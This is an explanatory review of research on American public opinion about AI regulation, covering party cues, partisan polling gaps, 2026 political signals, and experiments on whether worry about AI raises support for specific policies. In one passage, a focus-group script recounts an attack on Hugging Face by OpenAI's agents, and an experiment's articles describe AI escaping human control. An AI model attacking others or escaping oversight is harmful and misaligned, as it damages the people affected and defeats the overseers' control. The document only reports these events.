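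Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested this on Canada's 1988 election, in which the Conservatives supported a free-trade agreement with the United States and the two main opposition parties were against it. They used a survey of 3,609 people interviewed over 47 days. As predicted, the most politically aware third were more likely to know where the parties stood on ties with the United States (65%, against 30% of the least aware third). But among people who knew, party loyalty and values predicted opinion on the agreement just as well for the less aware as for the more aware. This counts against Zaller's claim about resistance but not against the idea that voters divide along party lines. If AI became the main issue in an election, inattentive voters might divide this way too.

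### Lenz on voters who follow their candidate

Voters often agree with the candidate they support, but they may have chosen the candidate because of a policy or adopted the policy because of the candidate. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz tested these explanations using panel surveys from before and after an issue became prominent. He found that people who learned they disagreed with their candidate mostly changed their opinion of the policy rather than switching candidates. In the 2000 presidential race, for example, many voters learned that George W. Bush wanted workers to invest part of their Social Security taxes and that Al Gore did not, and then adopted their own candidate's position.

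Twenty years after his book, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, called Lenz's work perhaps the strongest evidence yet that presidents and candidates can lead their supporters on major issues. He also found it troubling for his own theory, because Lenz's voters "parrot the party line, but do not vote it," giving these opinions little weight when they voted. For example, a Republican who adopts Trump's view that AI needs no new rules may still vote for a Republican senator who supports mandatory testing.

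### How climate opinion divided

Climate change is the example usually cited to warn AI campaigners that opinion can divide by party. In 1988, Republican presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to act against the greenhouse effect. In Gallup's polls in the late 1990s, Democrats and Republicans were still about equally likely to say that the effects of global warming had begun. Their views diverged over the following decade, after the parties had fought over the Kyoto treaty.

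Zaller reports that by 2008 Democratic and Republican voters differed on government action against warming, and that the split was largest among the best informed, which fits his model. In the best-informed quarter, 63% of those who wanted to leave Iraq also wanted action on warming, compared with 11% of everyone else. A view on the war doesn't imply a view on carbon dioxide, so voters most likely took both opinions from the same politicians. Zaller admits that data from a single point in time can't rule out shared values as the cause.

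The order of events is better evidence for party influence, but it doesn't show which leaders influenced voters. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of climate news and concluded that Republican voters had partly reacted against Democratic politicians, who appeared in the coverage more often than Republican sceptics. If they are right, a cause can lose one party's voters because the other party's leaders become its best-known supporters.

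### How far the parties differ on AI rules

AI started with few such cues. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws. They found broad support in both parties and think this was possible because neither party owned the issue. Sponsors could also choose which older dispute to attach AI to. A bill about biased police software can revive a familiar argument over race and crime, while a bill about insurance pricing may not. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part, so the survey may over-represent those interested in AI.

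Support for regulating AI grew in both parties between 2022 and 2023. The share of American local officials who thought AI should be regulated rose from 56% to 74%, and the share among Republican officials rose from 43% to 68%. Party leaders probably did not cause that rise, since neither party had yet taken a clear position. News about ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is a more likely cause.

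Trust in the government as a regulator looks much more partisan. Fox News' *Regulate AI?* found that in April 2023, under President Biden, 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans had some confidence that the government could regulate AI properly. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey from March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Republicans trusted the government to regulate AI more than Democrats did. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but the reversal suggests that many people were judging the president.

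In polls about AI rules themselves, the party gap ranges from slightly more support among Republicans to much more among Democrats. RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) asked about strict regulation in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* covers a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers a poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia.

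| Proposal | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government certification of AI | University of Maryland, August 2025 | 81% | 84% |
| Government audits of AI already in use | University of Maryland, August 2025 | 78% | 82% |
| Telling the government, on request, how decision-making AI was trained | University of Maryland, August 2025 | 76% | 77% |
| Strict government regulation | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% |
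| Formal review of the most advanced models before wide release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 76% | 64% |
| Pausing more advanced models | Politico, September 2026 (Harris and Trump voters) | 58% | 44% |
| More government regulation instead of companies regulating themselves | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | 82% | 61% |

Most Republicans support every proposal except the pause. The partisan gaps in 2026 are larger than in the Maryland survey, but this doesn't prove that the parties have moved apart, because the questions differ. Respondents in the Maryland survey also weighed arguments for and against before giving an opinion, at least on training data.

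Eichen and colleagues say Democrats and Republicans are "of one mind" because party had no significant effect once they accounted for ideology, income and other traits. That overstates their agreement, given the 12-point gap between them. Most conservatives are Republicans, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference that a campaigner would meet.

Larger partisan differences tend to appear where AI touches an older dispute. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of innovation. But about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI policy with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) reports that Trump's voters are particularly keen to keep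 a lead over China. Republican leaders often cite that lead as a reason to reject a slowdown, although their voters may have worried about China first.

### The leaders' signals in 2026

Leaders' positions on AI policy were unclear until recently. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in Trump's tax bill before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in 2025. That December, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, avoided taking a position on a new attempt to block state laws, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI*.

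The signals became much clearer in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, the third time in three days that he had resisted calls for safety rules (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also blamed a conspiracy that pleased only China (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*). Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies asking for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (The New Republic, *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*).

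Leading Democrats took the opposite position. According to EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail*, Barack Obama asked for concrete laws, and Kamala Harris wanted a slowdown, a federal oversight body and an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* that Senator Elizabeth Warren then backed a pause on advanced AI.

The division also became less clear in late September, when Trump signed a voluntary accord under which six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would police themselves. A Republican voter could take this to mean that AI needs controls after all, or that the accord is enough and Congress doesn't need to act.

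Two weeks earlier, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, had spoken one after the other at a Washington event organised by the Future of Life Institute. Both were hostile to AI companies, but they wanted different policies. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Sanders promoted his ban on superintelligence and hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a pause. Bannon wanted to stop exchanges of chips and knowledge with China and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. People in both camps could take from the event that it was acceptable to worry about AI, but they were not offered a common position on any rule.

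The Georgia poll in the table ran from 7 to 15 October, after all of these events. Respondents chose between more government regulation and company self-regulation, and 61% of Republicans chose more government regulation, even though Trump had recently signed an accord on self-regulation. This seems to contradict the view that voters follow leaders, but Zaller's model applies only to people who have received the message, and many of these voters may not have heard of the accord.

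### Experiments with party cues

Few researchers have randomly varied whether a party or leader endorses an AI rule. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) presents a survey experiment designed to vary both what a message argues and who delivers it. The messages cover racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of chatbots, so the experiment doesn't test how the messenger affects views on pausing or licensing frontier models.

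*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which some people were told about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates. Participants were then asked whether the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being. In one group of 1,477 people, who rated Republicans far more favourably than Democrats, 41% said yes. Because hearing that a candidate misused AI does not tell people where that candidate stands on a moratorium, the experiment tests whether people excuse misconduct by their own side rather than whether they adopt its policy positions.

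The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, ran a comparison that came closer to testing an elite cue. It surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in six states (*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. The three statements differed in content as well as author, so people may have preferred Hawley's argument regardless of who made it.

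Studies of other policies give firmer results. In two experiments by Ma and Miles (2025), people learned where the parties stood on an invented free-trade agreement. Support fell significantly when their own party opposed the agreement or the other party supported it. The second finding matters more to AI campaigners, because praise from Democrats could by itself put Republicans off a testing bill. When Americans saw party cues on five current policies, about half of the cues' influence on their opinions remained three days later.

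### What policy information can do

Critics of this view point out that people can resist their party when they know what a policy does. Chong and Mullinix (2019) found in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* that party cues had less influence on people's views of policies they could easily recognise as liberal or conservative. They wrote for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019) that almost anyone could tell that cutting unemployment benefits was conservative, but a preschool policy was harder to place. When people were given more information about a policy's consequences, their party was less able to change sides and keep their support.

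Applied to AI, this suggests that cues from parties and leaders should matter most for a pause or a ban on superintelligence, which don't fit neatly on the usual left-right scale. Cues should matter less for a federal licensing agency, which is easier to recognise as a liberal idea.

People also discount a cue when they doubt the motives behind it. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party significantly less when they learned that lobbying or donations had shaped its position. Both sides of the AI dispute now make such accusations. Vance implied in his Trojan horse remark that large companies want rules that suit them. According to Common Dreams, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen claims that technology investors funded Trump in return for "a free hand on AI policy".

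Defenders of this view reply that experiments ensure people see information they would seldom see otherwise. "Trump opposes AI guardrails" fits in a headline, but explaining the consequences of strict liability takes several paragraphs. A campaign that explains a measure well can weaken the influence of parties and leaders, but only on people who read the explanation.

The view explains opinions on data centres less well, because Trump strongly supported building them and his voters still disagreed. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 52% of Republicans in an August 2026 survey opposed one in their own community, and that many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted construction before the November elections. People can imagine a data centre's noise and its effect on their electricity bills without a politician's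 help, but they can't observe the effects of a testing standard as easily, so they may rely more on leaders when judging one.

Zaller's later work helps explain the candidates' behaviour. He concluded in 2012 that politicians often choose their positions by guessing what the public will want, so their cues influence opinion less than his book had claimed. A campaign might therefore change leaders' positions by persuading voters first, even if most voters later hear about the policy from the leaders.

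### When a campaign becomes identified with one party

If this view is right, a party label can cancel much of the effect of a campaign's arguments. The table extends the earlier example, in which an argument for a pause adds 5 points among both Harris's and Trump's voters. It assumes that the two groups are equal in size and that a Democratic label then adds 4 points among Harris's voters and subtracts 12 among Trump's.

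| Situation | Harris voters | Trump voters | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 58% | 44% | 51% | 14 points |
| After the argument alone | 63% | 49% | 56% | 14 points |
| After the argument with a Democratic label | 67% | 37% | 52% | 30 points |

The label more than doubles the gap and erases 4 of the 5 points the campaign had gained. The size of the label's effect is invented, and no experiment has measured it for a pause. But the example shows why a campaign could lose support even though its arguments persuade people in both parties.

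Voters may already associate AI with a party. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September 2026 that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. But the Los Angeles Times reports that few people in the October survey by the Associated Press and NORC thought either party had an advantage.

If party leaders keep dividing over AI policy, the gap between Republican and Democratic voters should widen first among people who follow politics, and mainly on measures leaders have named, such as a pause. Support for incident reporting, which has attracted much less attention, should stay similar in both parties. A campaign could slow the split only if Republicans trusted by Trump's voters endorsed the same measure as Democrats.

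## Whether greater worry about AI becomes support for particular policies

Most campaigners have no say in what party leaders tell their followers about AI, but they can try to make people more worried. Many expect worried people to want stricter rules, and the four views differ most on whether they are right. If greater worry leads to support for particular policies, a campaign only has to describe the danger. Otherwise, it has to make a separate case for each policy.

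### The correlation in the 2023 survey

People who see more danger in AI are much more likely to want restrictions on it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* measured this link using the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with four statements. One said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and the others said robots or AIs might harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations. The paper uses the average of the four ratings as its measure of perceived risk.

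The survey also had three statements about slowing AI development and three about banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient machines. Among people alike in age, gender, income, politics and trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself, perceiving one standard deviation more risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more support for bans. Age, gender, income and politics had small effects by comparison.

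Suppose for now that worry causes all of this extra support, and that a campaign raises worry by 0.2 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. Support for slowing AI would rise by 0.2 × 0.49, which is about 0.1 standard deviations. To convert this into percentage points, assume that people's support follows a bell curve and that everyone above some threshold answers yes. On an evenly split question, the threshold is at the middle of the curve, where people are most tightly packed, so a shift of 0.1 carries about 4 people in 100 across it. (The earlier table equated 0.10 standard deviations with 5 points because it used the spread of yes-or-no answers, not of the opinions behind them.)

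The gain shrinks if worry causes only part of the link, or if support is already high.

| Part of the link that worry causes | Rise from 50% support | Rise from 86% support |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.9 points | 2.1 points |
| Half | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| A quarter | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If people are evenly split on a ban, support for it might rise by nearly 5 points at most. A gain of 4 or 5 points could decide a close vote on a pause.

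### Why the correlation may mislead

Worry about AI and support for the policies may have a common cause. For example, people who are uneasy about new technology in general may both expect harm from AI and want it restrained. The researchers could adjust for trust in AI and its makers, which the survey measured, but not for attitudes it left out.

Support for a policy may also lead people to express more worry about AI. An illustrator who wants AI banned because it threatens their income has a reason to agree that it endangers future generations, even if they had never thought about that danger before the survey.

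The way people fill in questionnaires could also strengthen the measured link between perceived risk and support for bans. All four statements about danger and all three about bans expressed alarm, so a habit of agreeing with everything would raise both scores. The slowing scale had one reversed statement, which may partly explain why perceived risk predicted support for bans more strongly than support for slowing AI. The researchers checked for this kind of problem and found that one common factor accounted for 37% of the variation in their main measures, below the usual warning level of 50%. They describe the check as suggestive, not definitive. Careless answers add random errors, which weaken a correlation, so the true link could also be stronger than 0.49.

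Even if people's settled worry about AI leads them to support particular policies, worry raised by a campaign might not have the same effect. Someone who scores 6 on perceived risk may have read about AI for years and thought about what to do. An advertisement that moves a viewer from 4 to 4.3 supplies none of that thinking. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test cause and effect with these data and call for experiments that could.

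### An experiment with fear and hope

Johanna Roniger ran one of the few experiments that measured both worry about AI and support for specific policies, for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford in 2023. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

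The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk of extinction at 7 (extremely high) on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share of its readers who rated the risk at 1 was a third of the control group's.

Roniger then asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and about a six-month pause on some AI development. The fearful article raised support for the pause the most, which fits the theory that worry drives policy support. But all three articles raised support for the agency, and average support was highest after the hopeful one. The differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that hope works better. It does suggest that a less worrying message can win about as much support for an agency as a fearful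 one.

The control group makes this experiment better evidence than the correlation, but Roniger asks readers to interpret it with caution. She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical analysis. She also used only one article for each tone, so the difference between their effects could come from the quality of the writing rather than the tone. The fearful article raised both worry and support for a pause, but the experiment can't prove that the worry caused the support, because the article may have changed people's views of a pause directly.

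### The belief that regulation works

Roniger's explanation for the hopeful article's success is that its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. Feeling afraid still went with greater support for the agency, but so did the belief that an agency could do something about the danger. A simple formula shows why both might matter:

expected benefit of a rule = perceived danger × share of the danger the rule would remove

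Suppose someone rates the danger from AI at 40 out of 100 and thinks an agency would remove half of it, so they expect a benefit of 20. If a campaign raises their rating of the danger to 50, the expected benefit rises to 25. If the campaign instead convinces them that the agency would remove three-quarters of the danger, the expected benefit rises to 30. Someone who thinks the agency would remove none of the danger expects no benefit, no matter how worried they are.

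The 2023 survey fits this account. It measured trust in government with a single question, and also with a combined measure that averaged that question with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. In the full analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in the combined measure was associated with 0.16 standard deviations more support for slowing AI, compared with 0.08 for the single question. For bans, the figures were 0.12 and 0.08. Belief in the government's power to regulate therefore seems to matter in addition to trust, although this is again only a correlation.

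Roniger writes that Republicans saw more risk from AI than other people did but were less supportive of regulating it. Doubts about government competence may help explain this, since a voter who thinks federal agencies are incompetent can be very worried about AI and still see no point in creating another one. But some Republicans may oppose new agencies on principle, however effective they would be.

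Support for a pause seems to depend on a different kind of belief. In Roniger's experiment, people who felt more hopeful supported a pause less, and those who felt more fearful supported it more. That makes sense if people see a pause as a last resort, because anyone who thinks regulators can keep AI safe has less reason to stop its development. A campaign that asks for both a regulatory agency and a pause could therefore undermine one demand while arguing for the other.

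None of these studies varied only the belief that regulation works. Participants in Roniger's study reported that belief after reading an article, and those who already liked the idea of an agency may have been more willing to say it would work. The case for persuading people that rules are effective is therefore plausible but weaker than it looks in her summary.

### News stories tested before and after

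The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of extinction risk, tested existing news articles and videos. According to its *Paper Summary*, 500 Americans and Dutch people each saw one item and answered questions before and after it. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise. The summary describes wide support for government regulation among people who had become more aware of the risk, but it doesn't report how much of that support existed beforehand.

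A second test in April 2023 asked about a pause both before and after. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share of Americans who wanted laboratories to pause training for six months rose from 24% to 39%, while the share who answered no fell from 39% to 27%. Support for a pause imposed by the government rose from 22% to 35%. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports that concern about AI rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item. (One post gives 300 participants and the other 350. Since there were seven items and 50 people for each, 350 is more likely.)

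Support rose from 24% to 39%, more than the 2023 correlation of 0.49 would predict. Concern rose by about 1.2 points on average, or 0.4 standard deviations if answers had a standard deviation of 3 (a guess). Multiplying that by 0.49 gives a predicted rise in support of about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to take it from 24% to about 31%.

One possible reason is that some of the items argued for a pause directly. Support for a pause afterwards was highest, at 54%, among people who saw the CNN and CNBC reports, whose headlines both presented a pause as necessary. The Economist's item raised concern as much as CNN's did, but its headline was only about how to stop AI "going rogue", and its viewers were not among the most supportive of a pause. The pattern isn't perfect, because support was also below 54% among people who saw a Time article calling for AI to be shut down.

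Fox News coverage was the clearest example of worry rising without more support for a policy. The Fox article and video both raised concern, but the observatory found that "yes" answers on the pause fell in the Fox survey. With only 50 people per item, this could easily be chance.

The test also had no control group, and its purpose was easy to guess. A commenter on the study pointed out that users of Prolific, which supplied the participants, were mostly liberal and well educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden. The 15-point rise is best read as the largest effect such stories might have on an attentive and sympathetic audience.

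### Experiments that leave out the policy

Larger or more recent studies often measure worry about AI but not support for particular policies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

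The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.3, this matches the rise of 0.2 standard deviations in the worked example. So a few headlines can plausibly produce that much worry, at least for a few minutes.

Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition on responsible AI development and, in their second experiment, support for AI policies. They were studying whether talk of extinction distracts people from other harms, and the article's main text gives no results for these two measures. The data are public, so other researchers could analyse them, but the results might still be inconclusive. If the first experiment's 3,000 participants were split equally among four groups, chance alone could produce a gap of about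 5 percentage points between any two groups, which is more than the 4 points the correlation predicts.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why he expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

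Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates the most, by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered their estimates. This fits the idea that a new argument has more effect on someone who has considered few arguments before. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

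At a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Few people were left to persuade, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. No one had to say whether they supported a pause, a licensing agency or any other rule, and a person can call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority while wanting companies to deal with it themselves. The event also had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend.

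### Wanting action without choosing a measure

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran the largest experiment comparing general demand for action with support for particular measures, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three versions of a statement by a fictitious politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy. The pessimistic version predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, the optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, and the balanced version combined the two. A control group read no statement.

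In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the share who gave job losses as a reason rose by 12.1 points. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

People could then choose any of nine policies, including stronger regulation of AI and social media, a tax on robots and a universal income. All three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education slightly, and by similar amounts. If worry led to support for particular measures, the pessimistic statement should have raised support for regulation much more than the optimistic one did. Reading any statement about the subject may have made people pick a few more policies. The exception was the robot tax, which people who read the pessimistic statement were clearly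 more likely to choose than those who read the optimistic one.

The pessimistic statement had no detectable effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered it by 3 and 3.5 points. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign, but only about 3% signed on the petition website, which is a good reason to distrust stated intentions.

These results don't fit the simplest version of the reinforcement view either. The pessimistic and balanced statements weakened existing beliefs more than they strengthened them. They increased mentions of job losses mainly among people who had started out optimistic about AI.

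The main limitation for safety campaigners is that the study was about unemployment. A person who becomes worried about unemployment has no particular reason to want frontier models tested for dangerous abilities, and the researchers didn't ask about such testing. They also didn't ask people to rate how worried they were about AI after reading. The nearest measure was how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology, which did not differ significantly between the groups. The rise of 6.7 points may therefore have come from the politician's promise to act as much as from any fear.

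The table compares what the AI experiments measured. The Seismic Foundation and Social Change Lab, whose tests found extinction to be the weakest theme for prompting action, did not ask about particular policies either.

| Study | Comparison | Worry or perceived risk | Particular policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger | Control group | Rose most after the fearful article | Agency support rose after all three articles; pause support rose most after the fearful one |
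| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Same people before and after | Rose | Support for a pause rose |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Control group | Rose | Measured, but no results in the main text |
| Kestin and Soares | Same people before and after | Rose | Not measured |
| Battiston and colleagues | Control group | No clear change in fear for one's own job | Small changes, mostly similar after every statement |

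Roniger's dissertation is the only controlled study in the table that reports increases in both worry about AI catastrophe and support for a specific policy. Much campaign strategy depends on greater worry leading to policy support, but researchers have hardly tested whether it does.

### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

People may support rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe even if they don't fear one. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to show their reactions as they heard a script about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) lists six measures, including government testing of AI systems, incident reporting, a compulsory "kill switch" and tighter controls on chip exports. In the first round, participants supported all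 six whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals but not conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which made catastrophe seem plausible to many participants. The new script therefore made people more worried about catastrophe, but their earlier doubts about it had not been an obstacle to their support.

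Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Battiston and colleagues found nearly the opposite, as demand for intervention rose but support for particular policies changed little. The policies were very different, though, and people may support a kill switch more readily than a new tax. Some liberals supported the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them competently, which again suggests that belief in enforcement matters.

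Focus groups are a weak basis for conclusions about the country. Engagious gives no percentages, and the participants heard about job losses, harm to children and data centres before they discussed the policies. They may have been very worried about AI for those or other reasons, so the finding suggests that people can support rules without fearing catastrophe, but not that they would support them without being worried about AI at all.

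Polls offer some evidence that support for AI policies is partly separate from worry about AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that many more Americans supported than opposed measures to restrain AI, although people said they worried about it only a little. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* counts people as aware if they name AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction. By that measure, awareness rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in 2026. But according to an earlier post in the series, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, some of the people who don't name AI also support strict rules such as a government-imposed pause. Making these people more aware of the risk can add little support, because they already favour such rules.

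### Policy views that change without personal risk

In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia studied what happens when people use AI rather than read about it. In July 2023, they asked 1,041 working-age British adults to complete three tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

Using ChatGPT had no effect, on average, on how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs to technology, but it increased their support for government training programmes and led them to place themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues had expected users to want more help from the state because they had become more afraid for their jobs. They suggest instead that users expected to benefit from AI themselves but became more aware that others might not. If so, a campaign could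 win support for retraining by appealing to people's concern for others, without making them afraid for their own jobs.

Other results from the same experiment fit the theory that worry about AI drives support for policies. People who had used ChatGPT were between 7 and 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it, much as the 2023 correlation would predict. Using ChatGPT could have changed each view separately, so these results don't settle whether worry drives support. They do suggest that the link depends on the policy. Support for restricting AI seems to follow fear of AI more closely than support for retraining follows fear for one's own job.

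Participants in the experiment answered questions only about limits on "some forms of AI", not about a pause, testing or licensing specifically. They all already had ChatGPT accounts, so the effects might be different for people who had avoided the technology.

### Nuclear war on television

The 1983 film *The Day After* is a useful comparison because few campaigns have frightened so many people at once. Kevin Hopkins, a White House aide, saw it more than two weeks before the broadcast and warned that it "could have a significant effect on public opinion" (Hopkins (1983), in *The Day After*). Conservatives feared it would persuade people to support a freeze on nuclear weapons.

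More than 80 million Americans watched the television film *The Day After*, and researchers surveyed people nationwide by telephone before and after the broadcast that same evening. *Before and after The Day After* reports that the film did not transform views on nuclear war or armaments. The researchers also examined messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement against nuclear weapons. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Reagan, whose arms policy many of the film's admirers opposed.

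A survey taken the same night can't detect a change that takes months, and questions about policy can miss other effects. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, interviewed people at home two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They asked people how much nuclear war was on their minds and whether they thought their own political actions could help prevent it. The results contradicted the impression that reports of the opinion polls had given. The two studies may be compatible, since a film can make people think about nuclear war more often without changing which weapons they want the government to buy.

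Some later accounts, including Trippenbach and colleagues', give the film more credit for mobilising the public than the evidence from 1983 supports. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, is more careful about its effect on Reagan, who watched it at Camp David before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In Craig's account, the film and its aftermath made the world safer for a time. The diary shows that the film affected Reagan's mood, but not that it changed his policy. The arms treaty he signed in 1987 also needed a Soviet leader willing to sign it.

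In GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), Craig says the film caused only a "nominal shift" in public opinion because most people already favoured nuclear disarmament, which is another ceiling effect. If the film mattered because it moved Reagan, it is better evidence that campaigns work through leaders than that frightened voters demand particular policies.

### What climate research adds

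Climate researchers have measured beliefs and policy support in the same experiments far more often than AI researchers have. In *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (2021), Jacob Rode and colleagues combined the results of 76 experiments and similar studies. The average message or exercise moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. It moved support for climate policies less than it moved belief in climate change.

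Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues compared 11 short exercises in an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, 2024). Different exercises worked best for different outcomes. Making climate change feel closer to people's own lives raised belief the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Frightening or depressing information increased sharing of a message the most, by 12.1%. No exercise made people do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several made them do less.

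An AI campaign that judged its messages by how often people shared them might therefore choose the frightening ones and gain little support for its policy. But the comparison with climate policy probably understates what AI campaigns can do, because climate policy is a much older and more partisan issue.

The effect of the letter exercise can also depend heavily on its details. Reading a letter from a future child had no detectable effect on American parents' support for climate policy. In the 63-country experiment, people wrote the letter themselves and had to explain what they were doing to protect the planet, which may have made them think about solutions as well as danger.

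## Whether persuasion lasts and survives an opposing campaign

Most experiments on AI messages measure opinion within minutes of showing the message, before participants hear opposing arguments. A campaign for a testing law needs support that lasts until legislators vote, possibly months later, and opponents will use that time to explain what the law would cost. A message that raises support by 5 points in a survey may therefore have no effect by the time of the vote, because people forget it or hear a better argument against it.

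### How quickly advertising fades

In January 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for re-election as governor of Texas let political scientists randomly choose when its television advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how often they would run. The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio while interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*).

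J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports in its summary *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* that the advertisements improved Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks they aired. A week later the effect was practically zero (−0.17 points), and it had not returned when interviewers surveyed voters again five weeks later, just before the primary election.

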